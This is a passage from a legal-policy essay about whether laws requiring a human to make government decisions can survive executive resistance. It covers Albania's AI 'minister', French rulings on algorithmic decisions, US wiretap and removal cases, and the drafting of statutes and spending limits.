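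Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged this in the Constitutional Court. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank, that the president had exceeded his powers, and that Diella lacked the qualities a minister must have. Under Albania's constitution, anyone eligible for parliament, meaning any adult citizen, can be a minister. In November 2025, the court agreed to hear the case in full session.

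The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the majority did not rule on the merits. A fifth of the members of parliament can ask the court to review general rules, but these provisions were not general rules because they were addressed to one person, the prime minister. The members also could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

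On eligibility, the court held that Diella is a program with no legal personality and so was never a member of the cabinet. The constitutional tests for holding office therefore did not apply to it, according to the extracts in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). This is a problem for anyone who relies on a clause that assumes a human officer, because the requirement that a minister be a person did not stop the government from calling a program a minister. The court's reason for not applying the requirement was that the program did not meet it.

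Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought a minister must be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the result but criticised the majority for ruling on points the members had not raised, because later cases on those points could then be blocked as already decided. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes his opinion.

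The majority also stated that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the office to which the law gives the power. It said that agencies using AI must have a clear legal basis, provide human oversight and be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with it. On this reasoning, a losing bidder could challenge a tender that Diella had awarded alone, because no official with the legal power would have decided. But the award would probably stand if an official signed whatever the system recommended, and the decrees put the system under the prime minister. The court did not need these remarks to dismiss the request, so it is uncertain how closely later judges will follow them.

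Reports of the outcome differed in emphasis. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) noted that the appointment remains in force, while ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stressed that the court had not confirmed that it was constitutional. Both are correct, and a government can work for years with an appointment that is in force but not confirmed as constitutional.

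### The French limit on software that rewrites its own rules

France's Constitutional Council did rule on the merits. In May 2018, more than sixty senators asked it to strike down the new exception that let agencies decide by algorithm alone. They argued that an agency would be giving up its duty to assess each person's situation. They also said that self-learning software would end up making the rules, although the Constitution gives the power to make regulations to the prime minister, and that citizens could not know unpublished rules.

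The Council rejected the challenge in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June. It reasoned that an agency using an algorithm still assesses the individual, because the algorithm applies rules and criteria the agency set in advance. It concluded that the government gives up none of its power to make rules. The Council also relied on the law's safeguards, including those on notice, appeals and sensitive data. If a protected secret keeps the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, the agency may not base a decision on the algorithm alone.

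The Council derived the limit on learning systems from the agency's duty to explain how the algorithm was applied to the person. An agency cannot explain a rule that the software has changed without the agency's knowledge. The Council therefore concluded that software that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis for a decision unless the agency controls and validates the revisions.

This covers fewer AI systems than it seems to, because most learn during training and then stay fixed until somebody releases a new version. An agency that tests and approves each version could therefore claim to have validated the changes. The duty to explain is probably harder for current AI to meet. Nobody can yet give a reliable, detailed account of why a large language model produced a particular answer, and the model's own explanation may be plausible but wrong.

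It is also unclear how much of the decision is constitutional law. The Council took the limit from the wording of the statute, and it approved the safeguards as a package, without saying which ones the Constitution requires. If Parliament deleted the duty to explain, the Council might strike down the deletion, or it might find the remaining safeguards sufficient. On the main question in the case, the Council did establish that the French Constitution does not require a human to make an ordinary administrative decision in the first instance.

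The Council was stricter about secrecy in April 2020, when it ruled on Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. It held that after each admissions round, universities must publish the criteria they used and the extent to which they used algorithms. The ruling gave applicants part of what the National Assembly had refused them in 2018.

### What a constitutional court adds

Unlike a statute, a constitutional court can stop a legislature. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council struck out a phrase that would have let an ill-defined group of bodies process data on criminal convictions. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's law on automated police analysis of stored personal data. It also found a similar law in Hesse unconstitutional and gave the state until the end of September to replace it. Both state parliaments had passed their laws properly.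 If the sentence in the disability case were a constitutional right, a later majority that repealed it would face the same kind of review.

A court can act only if somebody brings a case. France makes this easy, because sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a law before it takes effect, without showing that it has harmed anyone. German citizens can file constitutional complaints themselves. Albania's rules allowed 39 members of parliament to bring a case but gave them no ground on which the court would decide it. US federal courts hear only people with a concrete injury, and the autopen dispute shows how long it can take for such a case to arise. Trump conceded that the validity of the pardons would "be up to a court", but a court would normally decide this only if prosecutors charged somebody who held one.

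The judges also have to be willing to decide, and the government has to obey. In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that hampered the Tribunal's work, and the government refused to publish the judgment. Under the Polish constitution a judgment takes effect on publication, so ministers could suspend it by withholding publication. Albanian rulings also take effect only after they appear in the official gazette. A party with enough seats to amend the constitution can use an amendment to overrule the court. Hungary's governing party did so in 2013, when it added to the constitution several provisions that the Constitutional Court had struck down.

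### Amendment or reinterpretation

Proposals for a constitutional requirement that humans make certain decisions are hard to find, and the drafts under debate in Washington are statutes. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 so that technological development must serve people and the law must protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court relied on the amendment to order a US company to delete a former senator's brain data. The amendment shows that a constitution can change quickly for a new technology when hardly any politician objects, though it does not require a person to decide anything.

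Rozenshtein considers an amendment unrealistic in the United States, because the last one was in 1992 and partisan division makes the procedure nearly impossible. Congress had proposed the 1992 amendment, on the pay of its members, in 1789, and the last one ratified within a few years of its proposal was in 1971. He has more hope for reinterpretation. Courts could hold that due process requires meaningful human oversight, that Congress may regulate the executive's use of AI, and that Congress must set clear standards before agencies deploy it. Each of these rulings would need five justices, while an amendment needs ratification by 38 states.

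Five justices could also use the clause that most plainly requires a human being to justify removing human judgment from the rest of the executive branch. Article II vests "the executive Power" in a single president, and the Supreme Court has increasingly read this to mean that the president must control everyone who uses that power. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would check every memo and decision against it, and the president would confirm a small sample from time to time. He argues that, by the Court's logic, this looks like perfect accountability to the one official whom the whole nation elects. He offers the scenario as a warning about where the theory leads.

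A president could use the same theory against the disability rule, arguing that Congress may not reserve a decision for an officer he cannot overrule. Attorney General William Wirt's advice to President Monroe in 1823 supports the other side. It said the president could not settle accounts that a statute had assigned to Treasury officials. Wirt thought the president had a duty to see that those officers did their work honestly, and to remove them if they did not, but could not do the work for them.

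## Whether the executive can be held to the rule

Wirt could only advise Monroe. If a president ignores such advice and breaks a legal requirement for a human decision that is still in force, the rule's effect depends on what a court, or an official willing to refuse, can do about it.

### The wiretap cases

In 1968 Congress made wiretapping a crime, with up to five years in prison, unless a judge had approved it first. Before federal agents could apply to a judge, the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated had to authorise each application.

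On 16 October 1970 a prosecutor in Maryland applied to tap the telephone of Nicholas Giordano, who had sold drugs to an undercover agent. The application stated that Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General, had reviewed and approved the request. According to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Giordano* (1974), Wilson had not reviewed it, and somebody in his office had signed his name. The office was acting on a memorandum that carried the initials of the Attorney General, John Mitchell, who had not seen the request because he was away from Washington. His executive assistant had concluded from his "knowledge of the Attorney General's actions on previous cases" that Mitchell would approve, and had arranged for the initials. *United States v. Abramson*, a ruling on a similar wiretap, names the assistant as Sol Lindenbaum.

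The government argued that a general statute lets the Attorney General delegate any of his functions. The justices replied that Congress had limited delegation in the wiretap law itself. They held that the law required the "mature judgment of a particular, responsible Department of Justice official" before anyone applied to a judge. A Senate report had explained that the purpose was to ensure that, if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person".

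In *Giordano*, the Court did not ask whether Lindenbaum had correctly guessed what the Attorney General would decide. Software that predicts an official's decision does the same thing he did, perhaps more accurately. Under the Court's reasoning, a prediction cannot replace a decision that a statute reserves to a named official.

The Court barred the government from using the recordings. It also excluded what agents had heard under an extension of the tap, which Mitchell had approved personally, because the extension relied on the first set of calls. This sanction worked because the government needed the courts both to authorize the tap and to convict. A judge could enforce the rule by refusing to admit evidence, without compelling the Attorney General to do anything. Congress had also written the exclusion into the statute. Giordano, who faced prison, had a strong reason to find out who had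 approved the tap, and the department could not repair the mistake afterwards.

An agency can stop a disability payment without a judge's approval. The claimant has to go to court to challenge the decision, and in the meantime the agency usually keeps the money.

The justices limited the remedy on the same day in *United States v. Chavez*. Mitchell stated in an affidavit that he had approved the tap on Umberto Chavez's phone himself, but the papers again named Wilson, whose deputies routinely signed for him. The appeals court had called this an "apparently deliberate deception of the courts". The Supreme Court did not condone the practice, but by five votes to four it refused to exclude the evidence on that ground, because the right person had made the decision and only the record was wrong. The proof that Mitchell had made the decision was his own affidavit, and a jury convicted him of perjury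 in the Watergate affair the following January. A court that protects the decision but not the record of it has to take the officials' word for who made it, as with the immigration board in *Accardi*.

Congress has since loosened the wiretap rule but kept it. In the 1980s it expanded the list of officials who may approve a tap, which now includes deputy assistant attorneys general in the Criminal Division.

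### Leaving a law unenforced

The executive can leave a law unenforced without going to court. In April 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025, and the ban took effect two days later. The next day President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, in the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025).

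The statute let the president grant one 90-day extension if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump did not use this provision. The April order, the White House's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025), told the Justice Department to "take no action to enforce" the law, and the House Republican Policy Committee lists four such delays by mid-September. Another order suspended enforcement for 120 more days while American and other investors set up a joint venture to run the app in the United States, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025). The ban therefore had almost no effect for a year, although large majorities in Congress had passed it and the Supreme Court had upheld it.

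App stores risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users, so they wanted assurances. In a letter to Google, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, the Justice Department promised no penalties and said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims. The public saw the department's letters only in July 2025, after a freedom of information request. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that, according to the letters, the president had reasoned that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs.

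The executive can ordinarily decline to prosecute, but the letters went further and told companies that they had "committed no violation of the act". Charlie Savage, a reporter who covers presidential power, contrasts this with President Obama's decision to defer some deportations. The Obama administration said it could revoke the reprieve and did not claim that the reprieve made anyone's presence lawful. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that the letters' promises would probably not bind a later administration.

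In 1838 the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of the president's claim. A postmaster general had refused to credit mail contractors with money that Congress had awarded them, and the Court held in *Kendall v. United States* that the duty to execute the laws does not imply a power to forbid their execution. The contractors could sue because they had lost money, but hardly anyone could show an injury from TikTok staying online.

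A claimant whose benefit a program has unlawfully ended is in the same position as the contractors. But some requirements for human decisions bind a contractor or software vendor and leave enforcement to government lawyers. A president could suspend those requirements with one order. The claim about foreign affairs could extend further, to rules on weapons and intelligence that bind the government itself.

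### Breach without an effective remedy

Inspectors general audit federal agencies from the inside. Since 2022, presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without the required notice or reasons. Eight sued. In September, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back. She reasoned that the president could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

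Her reasoning would be hard to fault if the notice were only a formality. But Congress wanted the 30 days' notice so that it could object while the inspector was still in office, and a declaration eight months later could not restore that chance.

The disability rule has the same weakness. If a court finds that no officer decided to end a claimant's payments, it will normally send the case back, and the agency can have an officer sign the same decision the next week. But if the court also orders payment for the months in between, the claimant gains something the inspectors general did not. An agency that had automated thousands of terminations would then owe a lot of money, which would deter it more than a judge's criticism.

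### The claim that Article II forbids the rule

A president can also argue that the rule was never valid. The law that set up the Federal Trade Commission let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district judge ordered Slaughter's return, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

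On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that officers who wield executive power must be removable at will, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had acted against a statute that a Supreme Court precedent supported, and fifteen months later the Court changed the law to allow what he had done.

The ruling settles less than its language suggests. It leaves open whether judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, keep their protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court also did not address "inferior officers", who work under other officials, and that its reasoning may affect administrative law judges and civil servants.

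The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued. The vote was 5 to 4, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had dismissed her for cause without letting her argue her case.

*Slaughter* is about who can be fired, so a statute that lets only an officer end a disability benefit would still require an officer. The president's power to replace an officer who refuses would be harder to limit, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules on how agencies do their work, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. A rule on who must decide is more like these than like protection from being fired, but the objection to an officer whom the president cannot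 overrule would remain.

Courts have strictly enforced quorum requirements, one kind of rule about human decision-makers. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members could not exercise the powers of the five-seat National Labor Relations Board, which put nearly 600 decisions in doubt. When Trump dismissed a board member in January 2025, the board lost its quorum again and could not decide cases for most of the year. Dismissals can therefore stop an agency's work where the law requires a human decision. A shortage of officers protects claimants if an officer must approve ending a benefit, but leaves them unpaid if an officer must approve granting one.

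### Getting a court to act

A person needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court, and Congress cannot create one just by writing a right into a statute. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover for the false label, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to other businesses. Someone whose benefit was unlawfully approved by a computer program instead of an officer could not sue over the officer's absence. The table applies these tests to several requirements.

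| Requirement | Who could sue over a breach | Does the government need a court to act? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named official approves a wiretap | The defendant | Yes | Finding out who approved it |
| A supervisor approves a tax penalty | The taxpayer | Only if the taxpayer contests the penalty | Many penalties are too small to fight |
| An officer ends a disability benefit | The claimant | No | Cost, delay and a second decision with the same result |
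| Human review under OMB's M-25-21 | Nobody, under the memorandum itself | No | The memorandum creates no rights for the public |
| A commander controls a weapon | Almost nobody | No | Secrecy, speed and judges' reluctance to review military decisions |

A court win may protect only the person who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court barred judges from issuing orders that protect people outside the case, although class actions remain possible. An agency can also lose individual cases and continue the practice. From 2015 Australia's welfare department used software to claim debts from benefit recipients by averaging their annual income, and it removed much of the human checking. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled that such debts had no legal basis. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment. The department did not appeal, and it kept the scheme until late 2019.

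Secrecy can keep people from challenging a breach in court. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 statute required. Newspapers revealed this in 2005, and lawyers, journalists and scholars sued. An appeals court dismissed their case in 2007 because they could not prove that the agency had listened to them. An Islamic charity got further, but only because the government had accidentally sent the charity's lawyers a classified document. A judge awarded damages, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012 because the statute did not clearly let people sue the government itself.

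AI would make such cases harder. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for software that nobody can fully explain inside a programme that the government keeps secret. A plaintiff who got past the secrecy would still have to show what the system had done.

Rozenshtein also imagines a foreign system probing the electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American military system detects it within milliseconds, chooses to counterattack and disables the other country's air defences three minutes after the first probe. An officer learns of this at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. The scenario assumes somebody authorised the system in advance to act this way. Once the attack had begun, nobody could enforce a rule requiring a human decision, so the rule would have to prevent that authorisation.

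Even with ordinary technology, the executive can act before a court is able to stop it. On 15 March 2025 a judge in Washington told the government to turn back aircraft carrying Venezuelans it was deporting under a 1798 wartime law, but the planes went on to El Salvador. The Supreme Court later held that people detained under that law must get notice and a chance to object, but the government had already deported those on the planes.

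### Signing without deciding

So far the executive has openly disregarded the rule or disputed it. It can also comply only on paper, and American courts are reluctant to examine how an official reached a decision he or she signed. In a dispute over stockyard prices in 1936, the Supreme Court declared that "the one who decides must hear". When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. Without strong evidence of bad faith, a claimant generally cannot ask an officer how long she spent on the file.

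Even an officer who tries to oversee government software may be a weak safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR's Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

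Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies ask. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, they often did so to detain people the tool would have released, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the software sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong. Training reduced people's deference to the software but did not eliminate it.

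Part of the difficulty is that an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to notice the software's mistakes. Green thinks the policies can also do harm by protecting the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man on a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require an agency to justify a high-stakes system publicly before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works.

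His survey has limits. He found the 41 documents by searching, so they are not a representative sample. Ten of them concern risk-scoring tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with members of the public. He cites one study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff did override many of the tool's errors.

Later research supports a more qualified conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the software and to hurt when the software was better. In Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, participants followed an algorithm's advice no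 more readily than a human expert's, so part of the problem may be deference to any adviser. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases did not noticeably improve their bail decisions, and the software alone would have done worse than the judges.

Almost all of this research tests whether people catch errors, but the argument for keeping officers as a check on the leadership depends on whether they will refuse or expose an unlawful instruction. An officer who cannot tell that a fraud score is slightly too high might still notice that every name on her list belongs to the same political party. If the software spreads those names thinly among hundreds of officers, none of them will see the pattern.

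Statistics can sometimes show that officials are signing off on decisions without really making them, when questioning the officials would not. Immigration officers decide whether to detain or release most people they arrest, and a risk-scoring program advises them. In 2017 the immigration agency removed the program's ability to recommend release. Officers could still overrule it, but the New York office went from releasing about 47% of low-risk people to about 3%, according to figures the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to make individual decisions. The plaintiffs needed years of records, which an agency has little reason to keep or release.

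### Officials whom the executive can dismiss

The executive also chooses who signs the decisions. The disability reviews of the 1980s, which concerned the same kind of benefit as the invented disability rule, show how much this matters. In 1981 the Reagan administration began reviewing disability claims much faster, and within about three years officers had told nearly half a million people that their payments would stop. The officers worked under strict instructions, and having people make the decisions did little to slow the terminations.

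Officials with more protection resisted. Claimants could appeal to administrative law judges, whom the Social Security Administration employed but could not dismiss at will, and these judges restored benefits in most of the appeals they heard. The agency targeted judges who often ruled for claimants by reviewing more of their decisions, and the judges' association sued. Several states, whose employees carried out the disability reviews, stopped processing terminations. In 1984 the administration suspended the disability reviews, and Congress voted unanimously to change the standard for ending benefits.

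Immigration judges have much weaker protection from dismissal. A statute requires an immigration judge to conduct most deportation proceedings, and the Attorney General appoints the judges. In 2025 the Justice Department dismissed dozens of them. A person still decides each case, as the law requires, but that person has seen colleagues lose their jobs. Changes in asylum law and in the mix of cases make it difficult to measure how much the dismissals have affected decisions. If courts extend *Slaughter* to administrative law judges, those who decide disability appeals could become similarly easy to dismiss.

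Officials with no protection from dismissal can still create difficulties for the executive by refusing an order. In February 2025 the Justice Department's leaders told prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, resigned rather than ask the court to dismiss the charges, and her letter explaining why became public. Several colleagues also resigned before a lawyer in Washington signed the request to dismiss.

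The judge then had to approve the dismissal. He dismissed the case in April, but permanently, so the administration could not use the threat of new charges to pressure the mayor. The leadership got its signature within days, so the requirement did not save the prosecution. But the leaders had to find someone willing to sign publicly, and a court learned the facts as a result.

### Rozenshtein's doubts and the reply to them

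Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require explainable decisions and a human in the loop for critical determinations, but he lists reasons this might fail. A president can veto limits on presidential power, and a majority large enough to override the veto is hard to imagine. The president also controls how the law is carried out, so officials could read it narrowly or ignore it. Classification could hide the systems the law covers, and the human could approve decisions without really reviewing them. Rozenshtein says he is more confident in his account of the problem than in his proposed solution.

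The wiretap law suggests that the veto is less of a barrier when a limit comes with a power the executive wants. The law restricted who could approve a tap, but it also gave federal prosecutors clear authority to use wiretap evidence in court. The Justice Department had itself asked Congress in 1961 to narrow the list of officials who could approve taps under an earlier bill. A bill that only takes power away has a much poorer chance of becoming law.

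The department's narrow reading of that law also failed once a defendant challenged it. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A claimant who can sue therefore has a better chance of holding the agency to the ordinary meaning of "decide", but Rozenshtein's objection still applies where nobody can sue.

On Green's evidence, he is probably right about rubber-stamping. But a required signature can be useful even when it is given carelessly, because it creates a record. The false papers in *Giordano* gave the defence something to disprove, and the inquiry that followed exposed the department's routine for every application. Software can keep far better logs than Mitchell's office did, but a log of what the system did may not identify the official responsible for it.

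The person who signs also takes a personal risk. Wiretapping without valid authority is a crime under the 1968 law, and victims can sue. Knowingly putting a false statement into an official record is also a crime. A president can pardon federal offences, and a sympathetic Attorney General will not prosecute them. The threat of prosecution therefore comes mainly from a later administration, which usually has five years to bring charges.

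A statute also gives an official better grounds for refusing an order than an OMB memorandum does. If a statute required an officer to decide each termination, she could refuse to approve terminations without reading them and invoke the legal protection for employees who refuse to break the law. That protection depends on the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on them. Trump dismissed the head of the Office and a member of the Board in February 2025.

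These replies help least with classified programmes, whose records may stay secret for decades. The National Security Agency and its predecessors copied international telegrams for thirty years before Senate investigators exposed the practice in 1975. Rozenshtein counts the reforms that followed among his reasons for hope, but in 2001 Bush's programme bypassed one of them, the 1978 statute on intelligence surveillance.

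## Drafting a requirement meant to last

The wording of a requirement affects how easily a claimant can prove a breach and how serious the consequences are for the agency. But no wording can force a president to obey a statute, as the surveillance programme of 2001 showed. The drafter has seven main choices. The first is the legal instrument, which limits most of the others.

### The instrument and the duty

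A memorandum is the least durable instrument, but its author can correct it within days, which suits an agency still learning what its software does. A regulation binds the agency without a vote in Congress, so it is often the best choice for a sympathetic administration facing a hostile legislature. A statute is the hardest of the three to undo, but its durability also depends on where it is placed in the law. Legislators often reopen AI acts and defence bills, whereas a requirement in the permanent benefits law sits among provisions that claimants' lawyers use every day.

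The statute can state the requirement and leave forms, training and record-keeping to a regulation, so the agency can adjust them without changing the requirement itself. The statute should also define "decision", because otherwise the agency could define the word so narrowly that the requirement has no effect.

The next choice is between a duty to decide and a duty to oversee. Oversight takes less staff time, since one officer can monitor thousands of cases, and it suits work where software must act faster than a person can or where mistakes are easy to reverse. A duty to decide takes an officer's time in every case, but each file then names the officer responsible, and a court can check whether that officer made the decision. Limiting the duty to decisions that hurt the claimant, as the disability rule does, reduces the time required.

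Neither duty prevents rubber-stamping. A limit on caseloads would probably do more to prevent it than the word "meaningful", because an inspector can count cases. The House's 2027 funding bill for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), printed in the Congressional Record's *Military Construction, Veterans Affairs, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), contains a mild version, which lets the department spend money to keep its rehabilitation programme to 125 veterans per member of staff. A binding limit on terminations per officer would force the agency to hire people or let cases pile up. During a backlog, claimants would keep their payments, including some who were no longer entitled to them.

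### The officer and the effect of a breach

Naming a senior official makes responsibility clear. Section 246 of the same House bill is stricter than most human-decision requirements that protect people. It bars money for new research on dogs, cats or monkeys unless the Secretary of Veterans Affairs approves it specifically and in writing. The Secretary must certify, among other things, that no other method would meet the scientific aim. He may not delegate the approval, and he must report to Congress at least 30 days before the research begins.

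That rule is workable because such experiments are rare. A Secretary who had to approve every benefit termination would sign them in bulk, so a benefits rule should name an officer who can read each file and protect that officer from dismissal for honest decisions. It should also define "officer" as a human being, since Albania's government has given a minister's title to a computer program.

A ban on delegation can determine whether a penalty for breach applies. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 provides that certain acts by an improperly appointed stand-in have "no force or effect" and that nobody may ratify them later. Courts apply this only to duties that the law reserves to one office. The Supreme Court's *Arthrex* decision gave the head of the patent office power to review patent judges' decisions. While that post was vacant, a subordinate denied Arthrex's request for review.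 In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the denial because the head of the office could have delegated the task. A drafter who copies the 1998 act's penalty must also forbid delegation, or the penalty may never apply.

Unless the statute makes a decision void when the requirement is breached, a claimant may have to prove that the breach changed the result. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), where the VA had not given veterans the notice that a statute required, the Supreme Court held that a veteran must normally show that such an error did harm. Under that rule, a claimant whose payments were stopped by a computer program would have to argue that an officer would have decided differently, which is very hard to prove. Courts have been stricter when the wrong people made the decision, as in the quorum cases, but a clause in the statute would remove the doubt.

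Voiding every decision made without an officer could take benefits away from claimants whom a program had correctly approved. The clause should therefore void only decisions that go against the claimant, and it should set a deadline for challenges so that old files do not stay open indefinitely. It should also require the agency to keep paying until an officer decides, so that an officer's later signature would end the benefit from that day without canceling payments already owed.

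### Lawsuits, waivers and starting dates

The claimant is the obvious plaintiff, because a lost payment is an injury that a federal court will recognise. The statute should state that she can sue the agency and recover the money, since courts do not assume that the government has agreed to pay damages. It should also cover her lawyer's fees, because many claims are otherwise too small to attract a lawyer. Congress could authorise claimants' organisations to sue on behalf of members who have lost payments, since a membership organisation generally need not show an injury of its own.

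Lawsuits are slow, and some of the money won will go to people who were not entitled to it, but reports from inside the government can supplement them. Section 242 of the House bill requires inspectors general to tell Congress within five days if a department withholds records from them. A similar duty to report when an agency ends benefits without an officer's decision would make inspectors general, rather than the agency's leaders, responsible for disclosure. The president can still dismiss them, however.

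A rule with no waiver is the easiest to enforce. The argument for allowing waivers is that an agency will otherwise break the rule in a real emergency, such as a flood that closes its offices, and its staff may get used to breaking it. A drafter who accepts this argument should give someone outside the agency the power to grant waivers, make each waiver expire, and require notice beforehand. M-25-21, by contrast, lets an agency's own official grant a waiver and report it afterwards.

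Renewals of an exception also need a limit. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, so an annual deadline does little to end an exception when the person who wants it can extend it alone. The statute could allow one extension and require a new Act of Congress for any more.

A law could instead require approval from a congressional committee, as section 244 of the House bill does for certain changes to veterans' health programmes. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can control executive decisions only by passing legislation, which the president can veto. Agencies often seek committee approval anyway, because the same committees write their budgets. This custom is useful, but a claimant could not rely on it in court.

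The last choice is when the rule takes effect. A later date gives the agency time to hire and train officers, but it also gives opponents time to change the rule before anyone has used it, as happened in Brazil, Colorado and the EU. A compromise is to apply the rule immediately where officers still make the decisions and set a fixed later date for decisions the agency has already automated.

The VA's case shows why a requirement is easier to meet if it takes effect early. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose to establish AI guardrails for VA in FY27 funding* reports the department's assurance that humans always make the final decision on claims. The VA's 2025 inventory listed 28 uses of AI in claims processing, most of them not yet deployed. A statute that took effect now would mostly require the department to keep doing what it says it already does, whereas a later one might require it to rehire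 people.

### Spending limits

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on something, without changing the law on how the agency decides. On 7 May 2026 Paul Gosar, a Republican from Arizona, proposed such a limit for the VA in *Amendment to H.R. 8469, as Reported* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have barred the VA from spending money in the funding bill on the final approval or denial of a disability compensation claim "using artificial intelligence". His spokesman told Nextgov that such claims often depend on complicated medical evidence and a person's credibility, and that AI should support the decision-maker.

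A spending limit is strong because officials cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld. The Antideficiency Act prohibits federal employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Employees who wilfully violate it can be criminally punished, and agencies must report violations to Congress. A spending limit also takes effect without a new regulation or regulator.

Courts can enforce these limits if someone with standing asks them to. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could block the department from spending money on their prosecutions. A veteran whose claim was refused would be in a weaker position, because Gosar's text gave no remedy and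 she would need a court to set the refusal aside. Prosecutors also seem never to have charged anyone under the Antideficiency Act, so its criminal penalty is largely theoretical.

The main weakness of a funding limit is that it expires with the funding, and Section 401 of the House bill ends most of the bill's funding after one fiscal year. The judges in *McIntosh* pointed out that Congress could restore the money at any time, and that the government could then prosecute people for what they had done in the meantime. The marijuana limit has survived for more than a decade because enough members of Congress have wanted it each year.

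Gosar's sentence had other weaknesses. It covered only funds "made available by this Act", so it would not have applied to money from earlier Acts, whereas section 254 of the same bill restricts money "in this or any other Act". It did not define artificial intelligence, so the department could have argued that the ban did not cover its older automated tools. It was also unclear whether an officer who relied on an AI summary would be making a determination "using" AI. Because the sentence covered approvals as well as denials, it could have slowed payments that nobody disputed.

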